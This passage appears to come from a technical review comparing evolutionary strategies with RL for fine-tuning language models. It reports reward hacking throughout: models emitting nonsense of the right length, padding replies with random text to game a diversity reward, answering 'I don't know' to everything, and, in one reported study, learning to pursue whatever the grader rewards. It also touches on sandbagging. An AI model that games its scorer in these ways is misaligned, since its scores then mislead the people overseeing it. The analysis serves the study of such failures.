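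| | EvoPref paper | Thesis |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Mistral-7B-Instruct | Llama-3-8B |
| Generations | 50 | 200 |
| Scores | Helpfulness, harmlessness, honesty | Reward, distance from other adapters' behaviour |
| What coverage counts | 50 prompt clusters | 75 cells of a behaviour grid |
| Coverage | 82.5% | 81.7% |

The two coverage figures measure different things in different systems, so neither replicates the other. Both accounts also give a figure of 47%. In the paper, this is the relative fall in the rate of near-identical replies compared with ORPO, while in the thesis it means that coverage is 47 percentage points higher than with DPO, another gradient method.

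The thesis reports a comparison that the paper lacks, in which one DPO model covered 34.7% of the grid and 28 DPO models trained from different random seeds together covered 54.3%. Having more models therefore accounted for about 20 of the 47 points. The other 27 or so are evidence for the evolutionary search, though its adapters had a lower average reward than the single DPO model (0.83 against 0.88).

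### Searching for variety as well as quality

EvoPref's archive separates adapters by their scores, so a terse adapter and a chatty one with the same three scores would compete for one cell. Quality-diversity search instead separates candidates by features that the designer doesn't want to maximise, such as length or tone. MAP-Elites, the best-known version, is described in *DéjàQ* (2026) as picking a candidate from the archive, mutating it, and finding the cell the result belongs in. The new candidate takes the cell if the cell is empty or if it has higher fitness than the one already there.

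*Parameter-Efficient Neuroevolution for Diverse LLM Generation* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) applies this idea without changing the model's weights. Its method, QD-LLM, evolves eight artificial tokens, made up of about 32,000 numbers, which go in front of the prompt. Each archive cell holds one text and the tokens that produced it. A story's cell depends on its meaning, sentiment, formality and reading level. Fitness is a weighted sum of GPT-4's scores for coherence, fluency and relevance, and doesn't include originality.

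Using Llama-3-70B, QD-LLM filled 52% of the cells for stories, compared with 37% for the earlier method QDAIF. Its QD-Score, which adds up the fitness of every occupied cell, was 63.3, compared with 44.8 for QDAIF. Both are gains of about 41%, so the improvement came from filling more cells, and the average story scored about the same as QDAIF's. As with EvoPref, the scorer that guided the search also produced the final result, although GPT-4's scores agreed well with 300 human ratings.

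The choice of features mattered more than token evolution. In tests on programming tasks, removing token evolution lowered the QD-Score by 16%. Defining the cells by meaning alone lowered it by 19%, and defining them only by explicit features such as program length lowered it by 27%.

QD-LLM also does more than EvoPref to reduce noise in its scores. A candidate with a lucky score can persist in an archive, because it keeps its cell until another candidate beats that score. QD-LLM scores each entry three times, uses the median, and regularly rescores a tenth of the archive. EvoPref's published algorithm rescores the population, but not the archive, on new prompts each generation. Kong and colleagues rescore every surviving candidate on new prompts, so a candidate has to do well repeatedly to stay.

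### Do more scores mean fewer loopholes?

The argument for adding scores is that an exploit then has to satisfy all of them. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends splitting a broad goal into explicit parts, so that length or style can't stand in for overall quality. Image generators provide some evidence for this. In *Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026), models trained on one checkable goal learned to omit or simplify backgrounds. Adding a score for human preference kept the required objects and improved the pictures. Using several rewards made such shortcuts milder and delayed them, but they could still dominate with enough training.

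On the other side, *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that each part added to a reward is one more thing to exploit. For example, *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) combined a reward for correct answers to school mathematics problems with a reward for diversity. The model learned to answer correctly and then add random text, which made its replies more diverse and went unpenalised because the correctness check covered only the answer. When replies had to resemble the prompt to earn credit for diversity, the model added random text on the prompt's topic. The loophole did not appear when a reward model scored the whole reply.

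The selection rule also affects whether an extra score helps. Under Pareto ranking, a candidate can be selected by exploiting just one score. A candidate with the highest score on one behaviour can't be dominated, and its crowding distance is infinite, so NSGA-II keeps it and breeds from it. Suppose one candidate in 1,000 exploits any given score, independently of the others, and a search tries 1,600 candidates, the equivalent of 50 generations of 32. The chance that at least one candidate exploits a score is 80% with one score and over 99% with three.

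With minimum thresholds, a candidate that is bad at all three behaviours has a one-in-a-billion chance of passing, because it needs three exploits. But a candidate that meets two thresholds without exploits needs only one, on the third score. Thresholds therefore work best when exploiting one score lowers another; for example, refusing every request lowers helpfulness. A weighted sum falls between these cases. With three equal weights, an exploit that adds 30 points to one score adds 10 to the total, which may or may not be enough to win.

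These figures assume that the scorers' mistakes are unrelated. If the reward model, the safety classifier and the accuracy judge all overrate confident, polished prose, a candidate that writes that way gains on every score and can pass every threshold. It may also push better candidates off the Pareto front. Kong and colleagues caution that their front is optimal only with respect to imperfect reward models, so a model with a better measured trade-off is not necessarily better aligned.

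## Does searching the weights exploit a flawed score less than reinforcement learning does?

Combining scores doesn't help when the scorers share a mistake, so it matters how readily the search finds that mistake. Qiu and colleagues argue that evolution strategies are less prone than reinforcement learning to exploit a flawed score. Their evidence is an experiment in which the score measured only length.

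### A reward for length alone

They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct to give shorter answers. Each prompt came with the shortest correct answer, s, and a reply y earned:

R = −|len(y) − len(s)|

Here len is the number of characters. There were only two training prompts: "Solve: 3 + 5 =", with the answer "8", and a question asking whether penguins can fly if all birds can fly and penguins are birds, with the answer "No". The premises of the second imply "Yes", but the reward uses only the answer's length. Replying to the first prompt with "7" or a single stray symbol therefore earns as much as replying "8".

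With a KL penalty of 0 or 0.01, GRPO sometimes exploited the flawed score by producing short strings of nonsense symbols. Higher penalties prevented this. Qiu and colleagues used no KL penalty with ES and saw no nonsense from it. Both methods generated 30 replies per prompt in each of 1,000 rounds.

The next table gives means and standard deviations over four runs for the settings with an average reward above 0.85. The test used eight new prompts, such as "Name one primary color", and sampled 20 replies to each.

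| Method | Setting | Reward | KL divergence from original | Nonsense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | No KL penalty | 0.867 ± 0.054 | 0.861 ± 0.614 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | KL penalty 0.01 | 0.871 ± 0.060 | 1.354 ± 0.873 | Sometimes |
| GRPO | KL penalty 0.0167 | 0.911 ± 0.038 | 1.591 ± 0.811 | No |
| GRPO | KL penalty 0.0464 | 0.881 ± 0.062 | 1.384 ± 1.187 | No |
| ES | Noise scale 0.001 | 0.889 ± 0.004 | 0.274 ± 0.096 | No |
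| ES | Noise scale 0.0015 | 0.919 ± 0.008 | 0.813 ± 0.212 | No |

The formula can't give a positive reward, so these figures are on a different scale, where 1 means the length matches exactly and 0 means it is off by 2,000 characters. A reward of 0.889 therefore means the replies were off by 222 characters on average. That is a lot for an answer like "Red", but a few very long replies could account for much of it, since the rewards under ES clustered near 1.

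ES and GRPO earned similar rewards, but ES was much more consistent, with standard deviations of 8 and 16 characters compared with 76 to 124 for GRPO. The first two rows leave out the GRPO models that produced nonsense, so they make GRPO with little or no penalty look better than it was. But GRPO with a penalty of 0.0167 produced no nonsense and earned a reward of 0.911. The practical advantage of ES was that it didn't require a search for the right penalty.

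Qiu and colleagues did 12 ES runs across three noise scales. If none of 12 independent runs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as 22%, at 95% confidence. They counted only nonsense as reward hacking, but a fluent wrong answer of the right length would get the same reward. They reported KL divergence but not the accuracy of the short answers.

The February 2026 revision describes the same conciseness set-up but adds stronger RL baselines on Countdown. These raise the best RL result for the three-billion-parameter model from 32.5% to 43.8%, compared with 60.5% for ES. For Llama-3.2-1B, the best of Qiu and colleagues' RL runs solved 14.9% of Countdown puzzles, but Abdi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs*, reached 37.6% with GRPO. The two teams' ES results were close, at 16.8% and 15.2%. A comparison with RL evidently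 depends heavily on how well the RL is set up, and the conciseness experiment compares ES only with GRPO.

### Averaging over nearby weights

Qiu and colleagues' main explanation is that ES, as the first section noted, maximises an average over nearby weights:

J(θ) = E[R(θ + σε)]

If an exploit works only at very particular weights, most of the models around it score badly, and the average is low.

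A model with a single weight shows how this works. Suppose the score has separate bell-shaped peaks. Averaging over noise of scale σ turns a peak of height h and width w (its standard deviation) into a wider one with height:

h · w/√(w² + σ²)

| Peak | Height | Width | Average at the top, σ = 0.1 | Average at the top, σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real improvement | 6 | 2 | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| Narrow exploit | 10 | 0.1 | 7.1 | 1.0 |
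| Broad exploit | 10 | 2 | 10.0 | 8.9 |

The narrow exploit beats the real improvement when there is little noise, but once σ passes about 0.13, the real improvement has the higher average. The broad exploit wins at every noise scale in the table.

The effect compounds when there are many weights. If a peak is ten times as wide as the noise scale in every direction, averaging over one direction lowers it by only 0.5%, but averaging over 1,000 directions lowers it by 99.3%. Averaging can therefore remove both exploits and real improvements even when they are not very narrow.

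A narrow peak can survive averaging if it is high enough. With σ = 1, the narrow exploit would win if its height were above 54. In the replies to *Replacing RL w/ Parameter-based Evolutionary Strategies*, a forum post about the paper, a commenter imagines 1,000 candidates, where one finds an exploit worth 100 points and the rest earn 1 point each. The update then moves most strongly towards the exploit, making it more likely to appear in the next round. A score with a maximum limits this problem.

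### Are exploits really narrower?

The argument assumes that exploits are narrower than real improvements, meaning that smaller changes to the weights would undo them. One commenter doubts this. The reward function doesn't distinguish exploits from real improvements, so there is no obvious reason why exploits should be narrower. The commenter suggests adding increasing amounts of noise to the weights of models that have learned an exploit, and checking whether their reward falls faster than that of other models.

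There seems to be no published test of whether searching the weights exploits a flawed score less than reinforcement learning does. The nearest evidence is in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*. Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026) trained Qwen3-4B on tasks with checkable answers, using evolution strategies (ES), which search the weights, and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method. They then moved the original weights in a straight line towards each trained model and beyond it. Accuracy rose within a very short distance towards the GRPO model and fell quickly past it, whereas it rose gradually over a much longer distance towards the ES model. GRPO's solutions look narrower, at least along that line, but the gains in accuracy were real, so a narrow solution is not necessarily an exploit.

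Qiu and colleagues treat the explanation as more settled in the introduction to their 2026 paper than in the discussion. In the introduction, they give averaging as the main reason ES is harder to hack. In the discussion, they propose a broader account, in which noise in the weights smooths a jagged reward landscape, and call it a hypothesis that still needs direct evidence.

The second reason they suggest is that RL adds randomness at every token, which gives it more chances to find a rewarded symbol. GRPO draws 30 replies per prompt in each round. If the original model replies with nonsense once in 1,000 attempts, GRPO would have a 95% chance of drawing a nonsense reply to a given prompt within 100 rounds, even if training didn't change the model. Once it draws one, it makes that reply more likely. ES uses greedy decoding, so it finds nonsense only if a perturbation turns the model's greedy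 reply into nonsense.

If averaging is what protects ES, it should protect against any narrow exploit. If greedy decoding is the reason, ES is safer only from exploits that are rare in the original model's replies, and has no advantage against habits the model already has, such as padding.

### Exploits that averaging keeps

Many of the exploits in earlier sections would probably survive small changes to the weights. A model that refuses every request can still do so after its weights lose some precision. Padding an answer with true but irrelevant statements, or setting every story in space, doesn't depend on exact weights either. By contrast, a solution to an arithmetic problem can fail if a single token changes.

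Averaging could then favour the exploit. Suppose a real improvement has height 6 and width 0.5, and an exploit has height 5 and width 2. Without noise, the real improvement scores higher. With σ = 1, its average falls to 2.7, while the exploit's falls only to 4.5. A model that always gives the same reply is an extreme case of a wide exploit, because noise hardly affects it.

Evolution strategies (ES) have already exploited a flawed score. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, rewarding only accurate self-reports produced a model that answered every question with "I don't know".

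That reward was also a simple rule. No published experiment seems to have compared the exploits that ES and RL find when training the same model against the same reward model or LLM judge. Guo and colleagues' comparisons used learned scorers but measured overall quality and coverage, not exploits. A learned judge is the harder case for ES, since a bias toward confident or ornate prose affects the scores of nearly all replies, and the search can raise those scores gradually by making the prose more confident or ornate.

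### How far does ES move the weights?

ES moves a model's weights much further than RL does. Abdi and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on Countdown with each method, and after 500 rounds ES had moved the weights about 1,000 times as far as GRPO had. Hoy and colleagues found that ES moved weights 87 to 107 times as far, and Ba and colleagues found 41 to 44 times as far across four models.

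Most of this movement has nothing to do with the task. As an earlier section explained, one ES step is about α√(d/N) long and almost entirely useless. Useless steps in unrelated directions don't add up in a straight line. Their squares add, so the total distance after T rounds should be about:

α√(Td/N)

Hoy and colleagues trained their model on four tasks in turn, with 100 rounds of ES for each. They used a learning rate α of 0.00075, a population of 30 and a model with about four billion weights. The formula needs nothing else, and it predicts the measured distances almost exactly:

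| Training completed | Rounds of ES | Predicted distance, ES | Measured distance, ES | Measured distance, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 100 | 86.6 | 87.3 | 1.00 |
| Mathematics | 200 | 122.5 | 122.8 | 1.15 |
| Chemistry | 300 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 1.65 |
| Reading comprehension | 400 | 173.2 | 173.0 | 1.84 |

So how far ES moves depends mainly on the designer's settings and hardly at all on what the model learns. How far GRPO moves depends on its learning rate and on whether a KL penalty limits it. Abdi and colleagues used a KL penalty and Hoy and colleagues turned it off, which probably explains part of the gap between their ratios. Because the ratios depend on these settings, none of the three is a fixed property of ES.

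Hoy and colleagues found that ES and GRPO also changed the weights in nearly perpendicular directions, yet models on the straight line between the two endpoints performed about as well as the endpoints. They attribute this to ES making a small useful change plus a very large one in directions that have little effect on the task.

A larger change to a model doesn't necessarily mean more reward hacking. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, argues that distance alone can't rank methods by how vulnerable they are, because a small change can make an exploit much more common and a large one can produce replies that the scorer judges accurately. (Wahi measures distance in replies, by KL divergence, but the point also applies to weights.) In one of Wahi's examples, a prompt edit that copied an LLM judge's preferred vocabulary raised the share of explanations the judge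 accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%, without changing the weights or the system's precision at identifying defects.

### Does the model forget other skills?

A change with no effect on the score can still damage something the score doesn't measure. Abdi and colleagues trained their model on 200 Countdown puzzles and tested it on HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of an everyday scene. With ES, Countdown accuracy came close to its maximum after about 200 rounds. HellaSwag accuracy kept falling after that and ended roughly 10% below its best, whereas it stayed stable with GRPO.

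Hoy and colleagues got a mixed result. After training on all four tasks, ES had lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 77.5% to 73.8%, while GRPO had raised it to 78.3%. On IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions, scores rose 2.2 points under ES and fell 1.3 under GRPO. ES also caused a larger loss on the first task, Countdown, where accuracy fell from 74.5% to 64.9% over the three later tasks (though with a standard deviation of almost nine points across runs), while under GRPO it stayed at about 70%. In a single run with a Llama model, Countdown accuracy under ES fell from 37.4% to 20.3%.

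Ba and colleagues report little forgetting. They trained three models on GSM8K and tested them on five other tasks, from general science to programming. They emphasise pass@32, the share of questions for which at least one of 32 sampled answers is correct. The next table gives the average change on the five tasks, in percentage points, calculated from their results:

| Model | ES, one answer | GRPO, one answer | ES, best of 32 | GRPO, best of 32 |
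|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | +0.1 | +0.7 | +0.8 | −0.1 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | +1.5 | +2.3 | +2.2 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.2 | −1.6 |

ES looks better than GRPO when models get 32 attempts at each question, and worse when they get one. The 32-attempt scores are weaker evidence that a model has kept its knowledge, because varied answers also raise them. GPQA, one of the five tasks, has four options per question, so random guessing would get almost every question right at least once in 32 attempts. But even with one attempt, the largest average loss under ES is half a point, which is not catastrophic.

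Ba and colleagues attribute the forgetting in Abdi and colleagues' results to overfitting on a small training set, and point out that the evidence came from one model, one training task and one test. The number of rounds is another possible cause. Once the model has learned the task, the useful part of the update has little left to improve, but the random movement continues at the same rate. This fits both the continued fall on HellaSwag and a comparison by Hoy and colleagues, in which 300 rounds per task gave higher accuracy on each task than 100 did, but harmed earlier tasks much more.

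| | Abdi and colleagues | Hoy and colleagues | Ba and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 200 Countdown puzzles | 200 questions for each of four tasks | Two passes through GSM8K |
| ES distance relative to GRPO | About 1,000 times | 87 to 107 times | 41 to 44 times |
| Effect of ES on other skills | Steady decline on HellaSwag | Worse on MMLU, better on IFEval | Little change on average |

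These studies differ in model, data, number of rounds and tests, so they can't separate the two explanations. Running ES for the same number of rounds on 200 questions and on several thousand could separate them. The results show that moving the weights a long way need not cause broad forgetting. Ba and colleagues also reset the smaller weight changes to zero, and accuracy on the trained task stayed broadly stable even with most of the changes removed. They ran this check only on the trained task, so it doesn't show whether the discarded changes had affected anything else.

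The studies agree better when we separate prompts that resemble the training task from those that don't. On Countdown itself, Hoy and colleagues found a lower KL divergence for ES than for GRPO (0.21 against 0.38), and Qiu and colleagues found a similar pattern for short answers. On other tasks, ES had the higher divergence. Training on mathematics shifted the model's chemistry answers by a median of 0.31 with ES and 0.01 with GRPO. Averaged over the whole sequence, the shift on other tasks was 53% of the shift on the trained task with ES and 23% with GRPO, although the ES figure varied widely across three runs.

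*Beyond the Best Guess*, from the same laboratory as Qiu and colleagues' paper, fits this pattern. It compared a mathematics model trained with ES to a published RL version of the same model on three mathematics benchmarks. The RL version could no longer solve 106 problems that the original model had solved, while the ES version lost 24. The ES version also solved 84 problems that the original had not, compared with 52 for the RL version. All three benchmarks are close to the training task, where ES seems to do the least damage.

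A low KL divergence in the conciseness experiment is not evidence that ES left the model's other behaviour unchanged, because the eight test prompts were short questions much like the two used in training. A designer who uses ES needs to test skills unrelated to the fitness function, because the search will keep changing the weights even if those skills get worse.

### Learning to please the grader

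An exploit can be a particular habit, such as writing nonsense of the right length. A model may also learn something more general, which is to pursue whatever its grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues (2026) tested for this in OpenAI's o3 in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*. They taught versions of the model from different stages of one RL run, which included no safety training, that their grader rewarded one thing and their users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what they believed the grader rewarded.

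*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) offers a mathematical framework for why traits spread during RL. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward. Working out what the grader rewards helps with both Countdown and chemistry, for example, while a trick specific to Countdown doesn't help with chemistry.

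Both papers are about RL, and nobody seems to have made the same measurement on a model trained with ES. The reasoning could also apply to ES, since a perturbation that made a model more attentive to its grader would raise its score on many kinds of prompt at once, and ES would move towards it. But ES runs on language models have mostly been short and limited to one narrow task, where attending to the grader has little advantage over learning the task. The low rate of reward hacking in those runs may therefore be weak evidence of what ES would do in long training on many tasks with learned judges.

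## What does a high-scoring change to the weights tell us about the model?

When a search finds a change to the weights that raises an accuracy score, this shows that the changed model earned more points on these prompts, not that those weights hold the model's accuracy. The model may reason better, but it may also lay out its answers differently, guess the most common option more often, or no longer run out of space before finishing. To find out which, a designer has to read the replies and check whether quite different changes would have earned the same points.

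### How common are helpful changes?

Gan and Isola measured how often a random perturbation helps. They define solution density as the probability that a perturbation raises the score by at least a margin m:

δ(m) = P[s(θ + ε) ≥ s(θ) + m]

Here s is the score, θ is the original weights, and ε is random noise with a standard deviation of 0.005 per weight. With m = 0, the density is the share of perturbations that do at least as well as the original model. Across Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters, with 500 perturbations per model, this share rose from 0% for the smallest model to 64% for the largest on GSM8K, and from 8% to 60% on Countdown.

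A perturbation that only shuffled which questions the model got right would pass this test about half the time, so 64% is not far above chance. Larger models may also just tolerate noise better. But density also rose with model size when the margin was five points, which is better evidence that large models have many helpful changes nearby.

Gan and Isola then asked whether the same perturbations help with every task. They ranked 500 perturbations on each of seven tasks and calculated:

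D = 1 − (average correlation between the rankings on two tasks)

D is 0 if every task ranks the perturbations in the same order and 1 if the rankings are unrelated. D rose with model size. Gan and Isola conclude that the perturbations are specialized, and that the ones that help most with one task tend to hurt others.

But noisy scores also raise D. Suppose the true correlation between two tasks is 0.8, but half the variance in each score is noise. The measured correlation would be 0.4, and D would be 0.6 instead of 0.2. Scoring each perturbation twice, on different questions, would show how much of the apparent specialisation comes from noise.

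A much smaller experiment suggests where the variety comes from. Gan and Isola trained a small network to continue curves, then perturbed it 1,000 times and looked for copies that continued a straight line well. Without pretraining, none did. After pretraining on straight lines alone, the original was already nearly perfect, so perturbing it didn't help. After pretraining on a mixture of lines, waves and other shapes, different copies continued the same opening in different ways, and some continued the straight line better than the original. In this case, the perturbations seem to have selected among patterns the network had already learned.

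### Format or reasoning?

In Gan and Isola's GSM8K prompt, the model has to put its final answer after the symbol "####". A strict checker reads only what follows that symbol. If the right answer is 18 and the reply ends "so she has 18 eggs left", it scores 0, the same as a reply with an arithmetic mistake. A perturbation that makes the model write "####" more often therefore raises its accuracy score even if its arithmetic stays the same.

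To separate the two effects, Gan and Isola compared the answers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct with those of RandOpt on a test of 1,319 questions. RandOpt is their guess-and-select method, which here took a vote among the best 50 of 3,000 altered models. The first row of the table is calculated from the others.

| Original model | After RandOpt | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | 55.4% |
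| Right number, wrong format | Correct | 19.0% |
| Wrong number | Correct | 12.3% |
| Correct | Wrong | 0.7% |

RandOpt's accuracy is the sum of the first three rows, 86.7%. The original model scored 56.1% under the same strict checker, so the net gain was 30.6 points. About three fifths of that gain came from format. In Gan and Isola's main results, the same original model scored 79.8% and RandOpt 87.1%, presumably because the checker there was more lenient. The apparent improvement in mathematics was therefore about 31 points with one checker and 7 with the other. Format also accounted for a large part of the gain from GRPO, so the problem isn't specific to random search.

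The 12.3% is better evidence of improved reasoning, but it comes from a vote of 50 models rather than from any one change to the weights. Voting can correct errors even if no single model is better than the original.

Noise could also raise a score by undoing sandbagging, which is when a model performs below its real ability. Gan and Isola think this is unlikely, because RandOpt also improved the base version of OLMo-3-7B, whose training data and methods are public and include no training to underperform.

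### The same gains from a frozen model

Dufour, Gardès and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Neural Thickets Without Weight Perturbations*, repeated the procedure without changing any weights. Before a language model picks its next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit. For each candidate, Dufour and colleagues drew one random number per token and added the same numbers to the logits at every step of every reply. One candidate might slightly favour "so" and avoid "however". They then kept the 50 candidates that scored best on 200 questions and took a vote, as in RandOpt.

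The next table shows their results for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, using Gan and Isola's code and 5,000 candidates for each kind of perturbation. The last column involves no selection among candidates. The original model answers each question 50 times with ordinary random sampling, and the most common answer is used. MATH-500 and OlympiadBench are harder mathematics tests, MBPP is programming, ROCStories is sentence ordering, and USPTO is sorting chemical reactions into ten classes.

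| Task | Original | Random weight changes | Random logit changes | Sampling and voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown | 66.6% | 91.8% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| GSM8K | 87.5% | 89.6% | 90.0% | 89.0% |
| MATH-500 | 51.0% | 70.0% | 72.7% | 67.3% |
| OlympiadBench | 27.0% | 38.0% | 39.9% | 38.2% |
| MBPP | 62.8% | 73.2% | 72.6% | 73.6% |
| ROCStories | 64.0% | 64.7% | 64.7% | 64.2% |
| USPTO | 28.6% | 42.6% | 39.8% | 36.3% |

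Across four models and seven tasks, the logit and weight changes were statistically indistinguishable in 22 of 28 comparisons. The logit changes did better in three, all in mathematics, and worse in the other three, which were on ROCStories and USPTO.

For this model, voting alone produced most of the gain on most tasks, but selection mattered more for weaker models. On Countdown, Qwen2.5-1.5B reached 24.9% with sampling and voting, 33.2% with weight changes and 40.4% with logit changes.

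A higher score on USPTO doesn't necessarily mean that a model has become better at chemistry. Both kinds of perturbation raised Qwen2.5-1.5B's score from 6.3% to 31.9%, which is exactly what a model would score by naming the most common class every time.

Dufour and colleagues also perturbed one part of the network at a time. On Countdown, changing any single component of OLMo's first layer produced at least 85% of the gain from changing every weight. When changing almost any part of the network produces a gain, we can't use that gain to identify which part does the arithmetic.

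The selected weight changes were also barely better than random ones on new Countdown questions. The original model solved 67.7% of them, compared with 69.4% for random changes and 69.7% for the selected ones. The best single change gained 11 points on the questions used to select it but only 2.4 on the new ones. The held-out test by Gröger and colleagues showed that the results varied between models. A held-out test shows whether a change has a repeatable effect, but not what the effect consists of.

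### What the rebuttal leaves standing

Dufour and colleagues reproduced the large gains but object to the explanation that the neighbourhood of the pretrained weights is full of task experts. They accept that the neighbourhood may still contain useful structure, and argue only that the gains don't require it.

A fixed set of logit changes could be stored as extra parameters in the output layer, so in that sense these candidates are nearby models too. They show that a nearby model can score well as part of a vote even if everything before its output layer is unchanged and the change only makes some words more likely and others less likely.

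Dufour and colleagues' explanation for why weight changes behave like logit changes holds best when the noise is small, because the change in the logits is then approximately proportional to the change in the weights. At a noise scale of 0.001, this approximation correctly predicted 89.7% of the cases in which a perturbation changed OLMo's preferred next token. At 0.004 it predicted 47.2%, and at 0.006 only 25.3%. Gan and Isola measured density at 0.005, where a perturbation may do more than shift word preferences in a simple way. Dufour and colleagues also tested language models only up to seven billion parameters, while density was highest at 32 billion.

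Voting cannot explain the results of ES either, because ES returns a single model. In Gan and Isola's comparison, ES raised the Countdown accuracy of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct from 10.0% to 55.6% with one answer per question. Some of that gain could still come from format, because the Countdown prompt also requires the answer in special tags.

### Pushing weights to extremes

An early attempt to map weights to functions used much larger changes. In *Mutagenesis screen to map the functions of parameters of Large Language Models*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024) borrowed a method from genetics, in which researchers alter genes and look for changes in the organism. They tested Llama2-7b and Zephyr, two open models with about seven billion parameters each. They divided each weight matrix into 64-by-64 blocks and, one block at a time, set every weight in the block to the matrix's highest or lowest value.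 They counted any difference from the original model's output as an effect.

The blocks that caused the most damage tended to line up along particular rows and columns, and some columns mattered for both multiple-choice questions and descriptive writing. The most striking changes were in Zephyr, where some mutations turned a description of the fruit fly's life cycle into a poem or a comic dialogue. Hu and colleagues call these "writer" mutations.

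These blocks may not control creative writing. When Hu and colleagues gave a model with one writer mutation 151 different prompts, 101 of its replies began with the word "staring". The original model's most common first word was "The". The mutation may only have made "staring" a very likely first word, and a text that begins "staring through a microscope" is likely to continue as a poem. We could test this by starting the original model's replies with "staring". If it also wrote poems, the first word would be enough to explain them, and we would have no need to assume that the block controls creativity.

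A similar problem arises with accuracy. Some mutations in one of Zephyr's matrices made the model answer multiple-choice questions with something other than A, B, C or D. When the altered models did give a letter, it was the same one the original had chosen, right or wrong. A score that marks any non-letter answer wrong would fall even though the model's choices had not changed.

The method has other limits:

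- Setting a block to zero changed the output far less often than setting it to an extreme value. The map therefore mostly shows where a strong artificial signal disrupts the model, which is not necessarily where the model normally performs a function.
- Each writing or programming experiment used a single prompt, and the replies involved random sampling with a fixed seed. A tiny change in probabilities can send such a reply down a different path, so many recorded effects may be trivial.
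- The accuracy test had only 21 questions, all on international law, and the original models answered 14 correctly. Many mutations that had any effect on this test changed just one answer.

### Different changes, one behaviour

Even when we know why a change works, changing different weights may fix the same problem. Kundu (2026), in *Same Fix, Different Weights*, repeated an experiment in which Takehi and colleagues had an AI model edit the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B to improve its mathematics. The unedited model usually gets stuck repeating phrases that begin with "Wait" until it reaches the 32,768-token limit without giving an answer.

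| | Takehi and colleagues | Kundu |
|---|---|---|
| Model that made the edit | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| Location of the edit | Two middle layers | Output layer and the scaling step before it |
| Weights changed | 131,072 | 6,144 |
| Accuracy on MATH-500 | 7.9% → 48.1% | 6.7% → 58.1% |
| Answers that reached the token limit | 93.0% → 33.1% | 93.3% → 32.7% |

The first edit removed a signal inside the network that was associated with looping. The second made the word "Wait" less likely and the marker that ends the model's reasoning more likely. It also scaled down all the logits, which has much the same effect as sampling with more randomness. Both edits roughly halved the gap to a perfect score, although they had no weights in common.

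Editing 6,144 weights raised the model's score from 6.7% to 58.1%, mainly by letting it finish its answers. In Kundu's test, every MATH-500 answer that the original model finished was already correct, so the rise doesn't show that those weights hold the model's mathematical ability. The same kind of editing did not help Gemma 3 270M, a small Google model that rarely loops.

Kundu also tested the scaling on its own. It accounted for 14.2 of the 51.4 points gained on MATH-500, but 30.0 of the 32.1 points gained on IFEval, which tests instruction following. The same edit therefore raised the two scores for largely different reasons. Kundu ran each editing budget only once, so the exact shares could differ in another run.

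Training methods can also reach one behaviour by different routes, as ES and GRPO did in the experiments by Hoy and colleagues.

### Starting from the weights instead

Decomposition works in the opposite direction from behavioural search, by splitting the weights into parts and then asking what each part does. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix W as a sum of very simple matrices, plus a small remainder:

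W ≈ Σ u_c v_cᵀ

Each term is the product of one column, u_c, and one row, v_cᵀ. It detects one pattern in the signal entering the matrix and adds one pattern to the signal leaving it. A second network learns to predict which terms the model needs for each token of a text. To check the predictions, the method switches off the terms predicted to be unnecessary, fully or partly and in many combinations, and measures how much the model's output changes. Some combinations are random, and an optimiser chooses others to disrupt the output as much as possible.

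The training favours decompositions that need few terms at a time. The decomposition of a model with 67 million parameters used about 10,000 terms, but needed only 205 of them for an average token. Many of the terms had a recognisable role, such as responding to a certain kind of verb.

Unlike a score, this gives a designer evidence about what happens when each part is missing, for text of every kind and without the designer having to name a behaviour first. But the decomposition is incomplete. With only the needed terms switched on, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8% to 12% of its training. The KL divergence from the original model was 0.83 when the optimiser had 20 steps to find a damaging combination, and 25 when it had 160. The model is also about a hundredth the size of those in most of the experiments above.

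Another approach is to write the weights for stated reasons from the start. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write small networks by hand, with no training. To test whether the explanations were complete, they asked a fresh session of the agent to rebuild each network from a description of at most 200 words. On 13 tasks such as sorting and multiplication, every rebuilt network was fully accurate.

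That accuracy is weak evidence, because the agent can already sort and multiply. The size of the rebuilt networks is stronger evidence. They averaged 1.7 times as many parameters as the originals, while networks built without the description had about 2,000 times as many. A direction found by ES has no such description, because nobody chose its billions of numbers for a reason.

### Controls for a causal claim

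Suppose a search produces a change that raises accuracy from 50% to 70%, and the designer wants to claim that it did so by improving the model's reasoning. These controls would support the claim:

1. Compare it with matched random changes. They should have the same size and affect the same matrices, and the designer should score them on the same new questions. For ES, a good match is a second run that shuffles the scores among the candidates in every round. Its updates are just as long, but the scores no longer guide them.

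2. Try to get the same gain from the output alone. If random logit changes, a different sampling temperature or a vote among ordinary samples also reaches 70%, the gain is not evidence of a change in the model's internal reasoning.

3. Score the replies in another way. A lenient checker that accepts the right number anywhere in the conclusion would remove most format effects. On multiple-choice tasks, the designer should also compare the result with always choosing the most common answer.

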